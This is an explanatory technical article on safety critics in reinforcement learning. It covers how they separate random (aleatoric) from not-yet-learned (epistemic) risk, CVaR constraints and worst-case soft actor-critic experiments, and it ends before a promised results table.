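# Separating epistemic from aleatoric risk in reinforcement-learning safety critics

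## What does a safety critic predict, and why can it be unsure?

A safety critic, or cost critic, is a learned function that predicts how much harm will follow if an agent takes a given action in a given situation and then behaves as usual. Researchers use it in safe reinforcement learning, which trains robots, simulated vehicles and other agents by trial and error while trying to avoid harm. A critic can predict a lot of harm because the action's outcome depends on chance and sometimes goes badly, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. It can also do so because it was trained on too few examples of the action and its prediction is mostly a guess, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A basic safety critic outputs a single number that doesn't separate the two.

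### Reward, cost and a limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The agent has to learn, from the rewards alone, a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a second learned function that estimates how much reward the policy will collect from then on.

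Safety is hard to fold into a single reward because the designer has to decide in advance how many metres of progress a broken arm is worth. The usual alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which tracks reward and cost separately. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a separate cost function and a cost limit d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) For example, in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold, and the limit is 5 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

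The cost return is the discounted sum of all costs from a given state and action onward:

$$Z_c(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later costs less weight. At γ = 0.9, a collision with a cost of 10 three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the cost return. Since the environment and the policy can both be random, the cost return is random too, and the same action in the same state can lead to a crash in one run and no crash in another.

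The agent must maximise its expected reward return while keeping its expected cost return at or below the limit d. New methods such as *SGPC* (2026) still start from this formulation. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, a single run can exceed it. For example, a policy with zero cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 40 in the tenth has an expected cost of 4, which satisfies a limit of 5. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly defines safety this way, as a bound on expected accumulated cost.

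### Learning from its own predictions

The basic safety critic estimates the mean of the cost return, $Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[Z_c(s,a)]$. One could train it by letting the agent run to the end of each episode, adding up the costs and fitting the critic to the totals. Such totals vary a great deal, as Murphy points out, because each one sums many random events, and the agent has to finish a run before it can learn from it. Critics therefore usually learn from bootstrapped targets. After a single step the agent knows the cost c it has just paid and the state s′ it has reached, and the critic's own prediction fills in the rest:

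$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

Here a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. Training nudges the prediction for the original state and action towards y.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) set a pattern that later work followed. The cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state, such as lying on the ground, and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the failure. The critic therefore predicts a discounted probability of failing. Suppose a legged robot tilts but stays up, the critic predicts 0.3 for the next state and action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The target is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the robot had fallen to the ground, the target would have been 1. Over many updates, high predictions spread backwards from the fall to the stumble before it, and then to the misstep before that. A delayed copy of the network supplies the next-step prediction,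 which keeps the targets from shifting with every update.

The correct prediction also depends on which policy acts afterwards. In data from a poor early policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous because reckless actions follow it. Srinivasan and colleagues addressed this by training the critic on recent runs of a policy that the critic was already constraining.

They tested the idea in two phases. The agent first learned in a setting that tolerated failures, then moved to a harder task with the critic in place. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during the second phase, while the same learning algorithm without a safety critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate was 1%. However, the accompanying safety proof makes the strong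 assumptions that the critic is accurate for every state and action the agent has experienced, and that the first phase covers everything the agent will meet in the second. They left queries about unfamiliar situations to future work.

Bootstrapping makes that gap more serious. Early in training, y is an observed cost plus a prediction from a network that has learned almost nothing, and the critic is trained to match that sum. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their control over costs during data collection fails when the critics lack data, especially at the start.

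### What agents do with the prediction

The most common use is to put the predicted cost into the policy's objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier. In the version that Li and colleagues give, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-d)\right]$$

where $Q_r$ is the expected reward return. The algorithm raises λ while the estimated cost exceeds d and lowers it again when there is room to spare. Take one action with an expected reward of 20 and an expected cost of 12, and another with a reward of 15 and a cost of 4. At λ = 0.5 the riskier action wins, by 14 to 13 (leaving out the term in d, which is the same for both). At λ = 1 it loses, by 8 to 11.

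A critic can also filter actions when the agent is choosing one. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several candidate actions, discard those whose predicted chance of failure exceeds a threshold, and pick from the rest. If none passes, the agent takes the action with the lowest predicted chance of failure. Raising the threshold lets the agent take more risk. With noise added to its movements, the agent took the long way around the lava pits at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between them at 0.2. Other filters change an action instead of rejecting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses the critic to find a small change that makes the proposed action acceptable.

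The critic's estimate can also determine which policy acts. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues train a task policy only to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to reduce the predicted risk. The recovery policy acts whenever the critic's estimate for the task policy's action exceeds a threshold. They argue that a single policy that has to explore and avoid harm at once tends to do both badly. In six simulated domains, their ratio of task successes to constraint violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method, and on a physical robot it was three times better. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a related method. It adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a deliberately pessimistic prediction of the cost to come, and switches to a fallback policy when the sum reaches d.

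All these schemes treat the prediction as correct, so the agent gives up a useful action when the prediction is too high and takes a harmful one when it is too low.

### From a mean to a distribution

A policy that always incurs a cost of 4 has the same expected cost as the policy above, which incurs a cost of 40 in one run out of ten. A distributional critic distinguishes the two because it predicts the whole distribution of the cost return. This distribution gives the variance and the probability of crossing a chosen threshold, and *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) lists access to both among the advantages of the approach.

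Most critics in this field describe the distribution by its quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so the 0.9-quantile of the cost return is the cost that nine runs in ten stay under. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) replaced the critic's single output with N outputs of equal weight, so with N = 10 each output represents a tenth of the probability. They worked with rewards, but the method applies unchanged to costs. The critic can still be trained by bootstrapping, with each target equal to the cost just incurred plus γ times one of the predicted cost returns for the next state.

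The training loss is what turns an output into a particular quantile. For the quantile at level τ and an error u, the target minus the prediction, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(u)=u\,(\tau-\mathbf{1}\{u<0\})$$

where the indicator is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low by 1 incurs a loss of 0.9, and a prediction that is too high by 1 incurs only 0.1. The output therefore settles where about nine targets in ten lie below it.

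For safety the upper end of the distribution matters most, and the usual summary of it is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose that ten costs are equally likely:

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 8, 15

The mean of the ten costs is 3. CVaR at level 0.2 is the mean of the worst two, 11.5, and at level 0.1 it is the single worst cost, 15. At level 1, CVaR equals the mean of all ten. A smaller level α is therefore more cautious, though some papers number the levels the other way round. With a limit of 5, this action passes a test on the mean but fails one on CVaR at level 0.5, which is 5.8. Yang and colleagues' worst-case soft actor-critic method replaces the mean with CVaR in this way.

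### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains, given what the agent observes, no matter how much data it collects. For example, gusts might push a drone into a wall on one in five flights through a gap between two buildings. After ten thousand flights, the operator can estimate that rate precisely but still won't know whether the next flight will hit the wall.

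Aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the agent observes. If the drone had a wind sensor, some of the gusts would become predictable and part of the spread would disappear. *JUCAL* (2026) makes this point about measuring additional features in general. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of model, since a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

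Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome distribution, which more data can reduce. For example, a wheeled robot that has only driven on dry concrete might reach a painted metal ramp. If its wheels would either always grip or always slip there, the outcome isn't random, and a few attempts would show which it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish this kind of uncertainty from randomness by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

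More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is informative about the case in question. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction in which all training data comes from one region and the question concerns another. The uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however large the dataset grows, but a single observation from the other region removes it. Similarly, if grip on concrete carries no information about grip on the ramp, another million steps on concrete will not reduce uncertainty about the ramp. If a small share η of the data comes from the region in question, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

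A safety critic might predict a failure probability of 0.2 for both the drone's gap and the robot's ramp. The drone's figure summarises thousands of flights. The network extrapolates the robot's figure from data on concrete, and the ramp's true failure probability may be 0 or 1. The number 0.2 does not show this difference, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that, in general, a single probability distribution cannot represent the difference either. In an example they borrow from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as an uncertain estimate from too little data.

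A distributional critic is therefore only a partial remedy. Dabney and colleagues stress that the distribution it learns is meant to capture randomness in the returns, not uncertainty about the estimate. On unfamiliar inputs, the learned quantiles are also unreliable, so *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns against reading their variance as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The critic still needs a second spread, over what the return distribution might be. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains one by considering many candidate versions of the environment and averaging over the randomness within each. For the ramp, one candidate has wheels that grip and an expected cost near zero, and another has wheels that slip and a high expected cost.

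The more common method, which also takes less computation, is to train an ensemble of critics with the same design and task but different random starting weights. Their predictions converge where data is plentiful and vary where it is scarce, because each critic extrapolates differently. Five critics might predict 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 for the gap, and 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 for the ramp. Both sets average 0.2, but the second is far more spread out. Li and colleagues are among those who use this disagreement between cost critics to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that the disagreement can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains, if the training procedure drives every critic to the same answer, and that in networks fitted exactly to a fixed dataset it can be just noise left over from the initial weights.

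## Why does it matter whether a hazard is random or not yet learned?

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, each with a 0.1 chance of causing harm on first use. Action K, like the drone's windy gap, has that same chance of causing harm on every use, whatever happened before, and the agent has enough data to be sure of the rate. Action U, like the robot's metal ramp, is unlearned. The agent thinks U is 90% likely never to cause harm and 10% likely to cause harm every time, and one trial would show which.

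Suppose action K has an independent 10% chance of causing harm on each use, while action U is either always harmful or always safe, with a 10% chance of being harmful. A critic that outputs a single number gives 0.1 for both. Over ten uses, the agent can expect one harm from K, with a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of at least one. With U, it can expect 0.1 harms if it stops after the first harm. If it continues regardless, it can expect one, because it has a 10% chance of suffering ten.

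| | K | U, stopping after a harm | U, never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm on the first use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance on the second use, after a harmless first | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance on the second use, after a harmful first | 0.1 | no second use | 1 |
| Expected harms over ten uses | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one harm in ten uses | 65% | 10% | 10% |

If the agent also gave up K after the first harm, the expected number of harms would fall to 0.65, but only because it would use K less, 6.5 times on average. The rate would still be one harm per ten uses. Under the same rule, the agent uses U 9.1 times on average and suffers one harm per 91 uses.

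The uses of K are independent, while all uses of U have the same outcome. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misclassifies that uncertainty may miss the dependence. An analyst who mistook U for K would put the chance of ten harms in a row at one in ten billion, when it is one in ten.

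Most real hazards lie between K and U. For example, an action might cause harm 1% of the time if it is of a good kind (probability 0.9) and 91% of the time if it is of a bad kind. The chance of harm on the first use is again 0.1, but it falls to about 0.02 after one harmless use and rises to about 0.83 after one harmful use. *Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) shows the same effect for a group of nuclear power plants with a low probability of failure. If one plant does fail, the probability that a second will fail can rise significantly. Even a coin landing heads should raise the probability of heads on the next toss, unless one is certain that the coin is fair.

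### What a trial is worth

Suppose that each use of K or U earns 3, a harm costs 40, and refusing earns nothing. A single use of either then has an expected value of 3 − 0.1 × 40 = −1, so an agent that looks only one step ahead refuses both. Ten uses of K are worth −10. With U, the agent can try once and continue only if nothing happens, which is worth

$$0.9\times 30 + 0.1\times(3-40) = 23.3$$

The first use still loses 1 on average, and the agent accepts the loss for the sake of what it learns.

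Decision analysts call this the value of information. Howard distinguishes between learning in advance whether an event will happen and learning its "definitive number", the probability one would assign to the event if one knew that number. Knowing the outcome is always worth at least as much as knowing the number. For U the two are the same, because the number is either 0 or 1, and learning it before the first trial would raise the value of the plan from 23.3 to 27. For K, the agent already knows the number, so learning it is worth nothing. Knowing in advance which uses will cause harm would be worth 27, but practice with K cannot provide that knowledge.

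Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a general form of this calculation. They measure uncertainty by the lowest expected loss that a decision-maker can achieve with its present beliefs, h. The benefit of gathering m more observations with a data-gathering policy π is the expected fall in that loss:

$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=h[p_n(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_{n+m}(z)]\big]$$

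Here z is the unknown quantity, and $p_n$ is the belief about it after n observations. Before any trial, an agent's best choice for a single use of U is to refuse, for a loss of 0. If another robot tries U first, the expected loss becomes 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = −2.7, so that trial lowers the expected loss of each later use by 2.7, while a trial of K doesn't lower it at all.

An agent should therefore avoid K or limit its use. If each harm counts as 1 and the limit on expected total harm is 0.5, the agent can use K five times. For U, the agent needs a way to find out that causes little harm. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) draw the same contrast for exploration in general. Very random regions are likely to be uninformative or dangerous, while unlearned ones may be promising.

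*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests an agent built on this principle in a small, ten-square grid. The agent subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty from each action's estimated value. It then draws a random value around the result, with a spread set by epistemic uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest draw, so it sometimes picks poorly known actions. The route along a cliff edge had an expected return of 4.8, but a gust knocked the agent off the ledge with probability 5%. The safe route returned 4 every time. The agent learned the safe route with the penalty, but without it settled on the ledge and kept falling. A variant that estimated randomness from the raw spread of its quantiles, which also widens with epistemic uncertainty, took longer to find the safe route and fell more often before finding it.

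An agent can run trials cautiously. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale rally car that started with a small range of cautious actions and widened the range only when its critics predicted with confidence that actions near the current limit were safe. An agent can also use other robots' logs as outside data, or ask a person. But Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), writing about chatbots in *Position*, point out that the user may not have the missing information and may lose interest if the questions go on too long.

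The data has to bear on U itself, just as the robot needs data from the ramp and not from more concrete. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a different source of data removes, and argues that a single epistemic score mixes up two recommendations, "collect more data" and "collect different data". In one of Young's simulations, adding more of the same uninformative data even increased the epistemic term slightly, from 0.0115 to 0.0145, as the sample grew from 2 to 32. Calibration checks won't reveal the problem. If an agent predicts a 0.1 probability of harm for many different actions like U, about one in ten of them will be harmful, and the critic will look well calibrated.

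Trials in the right place reduce uncertainty quickly, even when they are noisy. In Young's version where a trial gives the misleading answer one time in ten, each trial shrinks the upper bound on the remaining uncertainty by 40%.

### When only the combined probability counts

The distinction doesn't matter to an agent that will face only one choice. According to Howard, consistency requires that, without further information, the probability of a single occurrence equal the mean of the possible rates. For U that is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, the same as for K. No later decision can use the result, so the two actions are equally bad. The same seems to hold when the first harm is irreversible. For example, if a robot's first fall down a stairwell damages it beyond repair, learning that the stairwell is dangerous doesn't help it.

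Some decision theorists would dispute even the single-choice case. Many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing black from the second urn can justify both preferences. A Bayesian has to call this irrational. Others find that too harsh and hold that an agent may prefer K to U in a single choice, though the expected harm gives it no reason to.

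For single choices, then, the objection is largely right. It is weaker for irreversible harm, because the agent may have many uses ahead of it if it survives. Suppose the first harm destroys the robot at a cost of H, and each use still earns 3. K is worth using only if H is below 30, no matter how many uses are planned. U, with n planned uses, is worth trying if

$$H < 27n+3$$

For one use, U's threshold is 30, the same as K's, as the objection predicts. It rises to 273 for ten uses and 2,703 for a hundred. When H is between K's threshold and U's, an agent that can't tell the two actions apart makes the wrong decision about one of them, even though it could never recover from a first harm. The table also shows a difference over ten uses, with a 65% chance of being destroyed for an agent that keeps using K and a 10% chance for one that keeps using U. The agent has to refuse to try either action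 only when H exceeds the higher threshold, as it might if the harm is a person's death.

Even then, information from other sources is still useful. If an inspection, a simulation or a test with a dummy can show which kind of action U is, the agent can run it before the first real use, and in nine cases out of ten it gains a safe action. With K, even a perfect inspection would only confirm the rate of 0.1.

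The distinction also applies to groups of agents. If a hundred robots use K once, about ten of them are harmed. If they all use U at the same moment, most likely none is harmed, but there is a 10% chance that all hundred are. The expected number harmed is ten in both cases. Sending one robot first reduces that number to 0.1 for U and hardly changes it for K. However, the harm to the first robot may be irreversible.

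Stachowicz and Levine penalise both kinds of uncertainty because failures in their setting can be hard to reverse. A crash can damage the car and requires a person to reset it. They argue that epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures during training, before the robot has learned whether a failure might occur, and that aleatoric uncertainty dominates once the policy has settled. In terms of the example, they treat H as high and the cautious trial as the way to lower it, since a slow car that slips does less damage.

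### Is the line between the two objective?

So far K has been random and U unlearned by stipulation, but real hazards are not labeled. Suppose a robot regularly passes a door, and on one pass in ten somebody opens it into the robot's path. The robot cannot see through the door, so for the robot this is action K, and even ten thousand passes will not help it predict the next collision. (A guard whose position in a maze is hidden from the agent poses the same kind of danger.) Now suppose an engineer mounts a motion detector behind the door, which helps the robot as a wind sensor would help the drone. At first the robot does not know what the detector's signal means, so its uncertainty is partly epistemic. After some passes it learns to wait when the signal is on, and the collisions stop, even though the door and the people are the same as before.

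Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no such possibility. As Kirchhof and colleagues summarise the argument, the label is ultimately a subjective choice that communicates which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

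*The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making* explains that a simpler model of ground motion has larger aleatory variability and smaller epistemic uncertainty than a more detailed one, because it treats the effects it leaves out as random variability. So an engineer could lower the epistemic uncertainty of a hazard estimate by using a cruder model, without learning anything about earthquakes. Likewise, leaving inputs out of a safety critic can lower its epistemic uncertainty without improving its knowledge of the hazard.

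One reply is to hold the inputs fixed. *JUCAL* treats measuring extra features as reformulating the problem. On this view, the detector at the door creates a new problem with its own, smaller aleatoric part, and no uncertainty has moved from aleatoric to epistemic. This works well for a robot with fixed sensors but less well for an agent that can decide to look. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a chatbot whose uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far, yet also reducible because it can ask follow-up questions. The same goes for a robot that could stop and open the door a crack.

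Structural engineers also have reason to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) attribute aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer, and argue that blending them can seriously bias an analysis. They take a component with a mean strength of 50 and a mean load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those figures are exact, the probability of failure is 0.27%. But engineers estimate such figures from limited data. If the true mean strength were 45, the same formula would give about 1%, nearly four times as much. An engineer who saw only a single averaged probability would not know that a few more strength tests could settle which value is right.

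*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* accepts that whether a die roll counts as random depends on the model, since the roll is deterministic given enough microscopic detail. It makes an exception for radioactive decay, because in standard quantum mechanics no richer model removes that randomness. The hazards that robots face, such as gusts, loose gravel and people behind doors, are much more like the die roll.

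The machine-learning critics also complain that researchers don't agree on what "epistemic uncertainty" means. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed an event's probability down to either 0 or 1, as the agent has with U. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, it is highest when the two are equally likely. If it means the number of hypotheses left, it is close to zero because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, it depends on what data the learner has seen nearby. Disagreement is the useful measure for deciding whether to try U, because a trial is worth making when the best action depends on which remaining hypothesis is true.

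Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves some error no matter how much data is collected. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because no model in the chosen class can reduce it, while others disagree because a better class of models could. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that a practitioner who calls it aleatoric may stop looking for a better model. A safety critic could then make an agent permanently avoid a route that a larger network would have recognised as safe.

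Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that the two-way split can't express all the meanings researchers have given it, and they propose replacing it. They argue that which part of an uncertainty is reducible depends entirely on the loss attached to the decision, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy for gathering data. With the loss and learning method from the example, a policy removes all the uncertainty about U if it tries U once, and none if it never does. The answer stops depending on the data-gathering policy only under strict conditions, such as a correct model, exact updating and data from the whole range of inputs.

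That seems the right way to read the dispute for safety critics. The designer chooses the sensors, model and permitted trials. Given those choices, whether another hundred passes by the door will make the next collision predictable is a fact about the world, and a critic's estimate of it can be wrong. Kirchhof and colleagues still see a use for the two terms in training, particularly in deciding which data to collect next, as long as researchers state how they define them and what they want the estimates for.

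## How do worst-case actor-critic methods limit random harm?

More data doesn't make the drone's windy gap safer, so an agent facing that kind of hazard can only limit how much harm it accepts. A limit on the mean cost does this poorly. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a two-step task. At each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, for no reward and no cost. The limit on the cost of an episode is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step satisfies this limit on average, since even after a first move the expected total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. But the agent moves twice in 81% of episodes, and the cost of those episodes is 2, which exceeds the limit.

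All the randomness in this task comes from the policy. WCSAC, short for worst-case soft actor-critic, counts it together with the randomness of the environment and puts the limit on the tail of the resulting cost return:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_c)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z_c \mid Z_c\ge F^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big]\le d$$

Here $F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the quantile that only the worst fraction α of outcomes reaches. The constraint must hold for every state and action along the trajectory. At α = 1 it becomes the usual constraint on the mean. At smaller α it also keeps the probability of exceeding the limit at or below α, because the average of the worst outcomes is at least as high as the mildest of them.

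A constraint at α = 0.5 applied to a whole episode of the two-step task would cap the agent's probability of moving at about 0.69. At that probability, the agent would exceed the limit in 47.5% of episodes and collect an average reward of 1.38, down from 1.8.

### One round of training

WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for staying somewhat random so that it keeps exploring. The agent stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of stored steps. Each round of training updates the critics, the actor and the Lagrange multiplier.

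In the 2021 version the cost critic consists of two networks. One predicts the mean of the cost return, $Q_c$, and learns from the usual bootstrapped target. The other predicts the variance, $V_c$, and its target also uses the critic's predictions for the next step:

$$V_c(s,a)=c^2-Q_c(s,a)^2+2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s',a')]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s',a')+Q_c(s',a')^2\big]$$

If the predicted means are exact, this simplifies to γ² times the sum of the average of the next variances and the variance of the next means. Suppose an action has zero immediate cost and leads with equal chance to one of two states, with mean costs of 6 and 14 and a variance of 9 each. With no discounting, the action's mean cost is 10. Its variance is 25, with 9 from what happens after the next state and 16 from not knowing which state comes next, so the standard deviation is 5.

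The critic then assumes that the cost return follows a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, for which the CVaR has a closed formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q_c+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c}$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and φ is its density. The fraction depends only on the risk level α. It is 0 at α = 1, about 0.80 at 0.5, 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.67 at 0.01. For a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the CVaR at 0.1 is about 18.8. This exceeds a limit of 15, even though the mean is well below it. The agent could comply by lowering the mean to 6.2, or by keeping the mean at 10 and reducing the standard deviation to about 2.8.

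Next, the actor update minimises the loss

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a|s)-Q_r(s,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a)\big]$$

over states from the replay buffer and actions from the current policy π. The term with β is the bonus for randomness. The only change from the mean-based version is that CVaR takes the place of the expected cost. Take again the policy that always costs 4 and the one that costs 40 in one run out of ten. At λ = 0.5, a mean-based penalty is 2 for both, while a penalty on the CVaR at 0.1 is 2 for the steady policy and 20 for the erratic one.

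The multiplier update works as before, except that it compares the limit with the estimated CVaR, averaged over the batch. In the example with a CVaR of 18.8 and a limit of 15, λ increases. A mean-based method would lower λ because the mean cost of 10 is below the limit.

The critic predicts discounted costs, so the cost limit needs discounting too. In their extended version of the algorithm, Yang and colleagues do this by spreading the limit evenly over the episode, so a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5 at γ = 0.99. They concede that costs are rarely spread so evenly in real episodes.

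### How bad the tail can get under a limit on the mean

Yang and colleagues first tested the Gaussian version on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a fixed hazardous area. Each step inside the area added a cost of 1, and the limit was 15 per episode. After training, they ran each agent 300 times.

| Agent | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mean | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
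| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The mean-limited agent met its constraint with a mean cost of 14.3, but the worst tenth of its runs cost 141.8 on average (its CVaR at level 0.1). When costs are never negative, the CVaR at level α can't exceed the mean divided by α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses this bound in its analysis. For this agent the bound is 143, so its tail was about as bad as possible for that mean, and nearly all of its cost came from one run in ten.

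Each WCSAC agent met the constraint it trained with, but only the one with α = 0.1 kept the worst tenth of runs under 15, and it earned the lowest reward of the four. An agent without any constraint scored 0.97, and one acting at random scored −20.10. The agent with α = 0.5 stayed far below its limit of 15, with a CVaR of 3.6. This may be partly because the bell-curve formula can overstate the tail as well as understate it.

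### When costs don't follow a bell curve

Suppose an action causes 100 units of harm with probability 0.05 and otherwise none. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 21.8. The worst 5% of outcomes all cause 100 units, so the true CVaR at 0.05 is 100. The Gaussian formula gives 5 + 2.06 × 21.8, or about 50, so the action would pass a limit of 60.

| Level α | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
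|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True CVaR | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian formula | 22.4 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 50.0 | 63.1 |

The formula is too cautious at mild risk levels and too lenient at strict ones. Rare, severe accidents produce this kind of distribution, and a designer who fears them will choose a strict level, where the formula underestimates the risk. Perfect estimates of the mean and variance would not fix this error, because it comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

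The extended version of WCSAC therefore replaces the two networks with an implicit quantile network. This network takes the level τ as an input, along with the state and action, and outputs the quantile at that level rather than a fixed set of values. During training, the algorithm draws random levels τ and τ′ between 0 and 1 and compares the critic's τ-quantile for the present step with the current cost plus γ times its τ′-quantile for the next step. The quantile loss then raises or lowers the prediction as before.

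To estimate the CVaR, the algorithm draws levels only from the range 1 − α to 1 and averages the critic's outputs. For the action that costs 100 with probability 0.05, a well-trained critic outputs 0 for every level below 0.95 and 100 for every level above it. At α = 0.05 every draw gives 100, which is the correct CVaR. At α = 0.1 about half the draws give 100 and the rest give 0, so the average is close to the correct value of 50.

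This critic can represent a distribution of any shape if the network is large enough. However, Yang and colleagues use a smoothed quantile loss to make training easier, and they note that the smoothing can distort the learned distribution. They leave the size of the distortion to future research.

### Spies and robots

They invented a game about an agency that sends spies on missions to test the effect of shape alone. On each mission, a spy chooses a boldness level, a, between 0 and 1. Bolder missions bring in more information, which is the reward, and leave more traces, which are the cost. A mission's cost is random, between 0.5a and 1.5a.

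In one version, each spy goes on 100 missions and the limit on the total cost is 25. The total is a sum of many independent costs, so its distribution is close to a narrow bell curve. A spy who always chose a = 0.25 would have an expected cost of 25, and lowering a to about 0.24 would be enough to bring the CVaR at 0.1 under the limit. In the other version, the limit is 15, and spies who average a reward of 0.15 or less over their first five missions have to retire. The cost distribution then has two peaks, one for short careers and one for full ones.

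Yang and colleagues trained both critics for 30,000 steps and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. At α = 1, both policies roughly met the limit in both games. At α = 0.1 in the single-peaked game, both kept the CVaR under the limit of 25, but the quantile critic's policy was less needlessly cautious and came closer to it. In the two-peaked game, only the Gaussian critic's policy exceeded the limit of 15. When they varied the risk level in that game, the Gaussian critic's policy was safe only for α between 0.7 and 1, and it did worse as α fell. The quantile critic's policy was safe at every level, though it became increasingly overcautious as α fell.

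That pattern fits the explanation based on shape, because the variance matters less as α approaches 1. The results on robot tasks are harder to explain. Yang and colleagues used simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym. In PointGoal, a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. In CarButton, a car-like robot has to press the right button while avoiding hazards and moving objects. Each step with an unsafe contact counts as 1 toward a limit of 25 per episode. The agents trained for 4.5 million steps with ten random seeds, and the figures below are averages over 1,000 test episodes.

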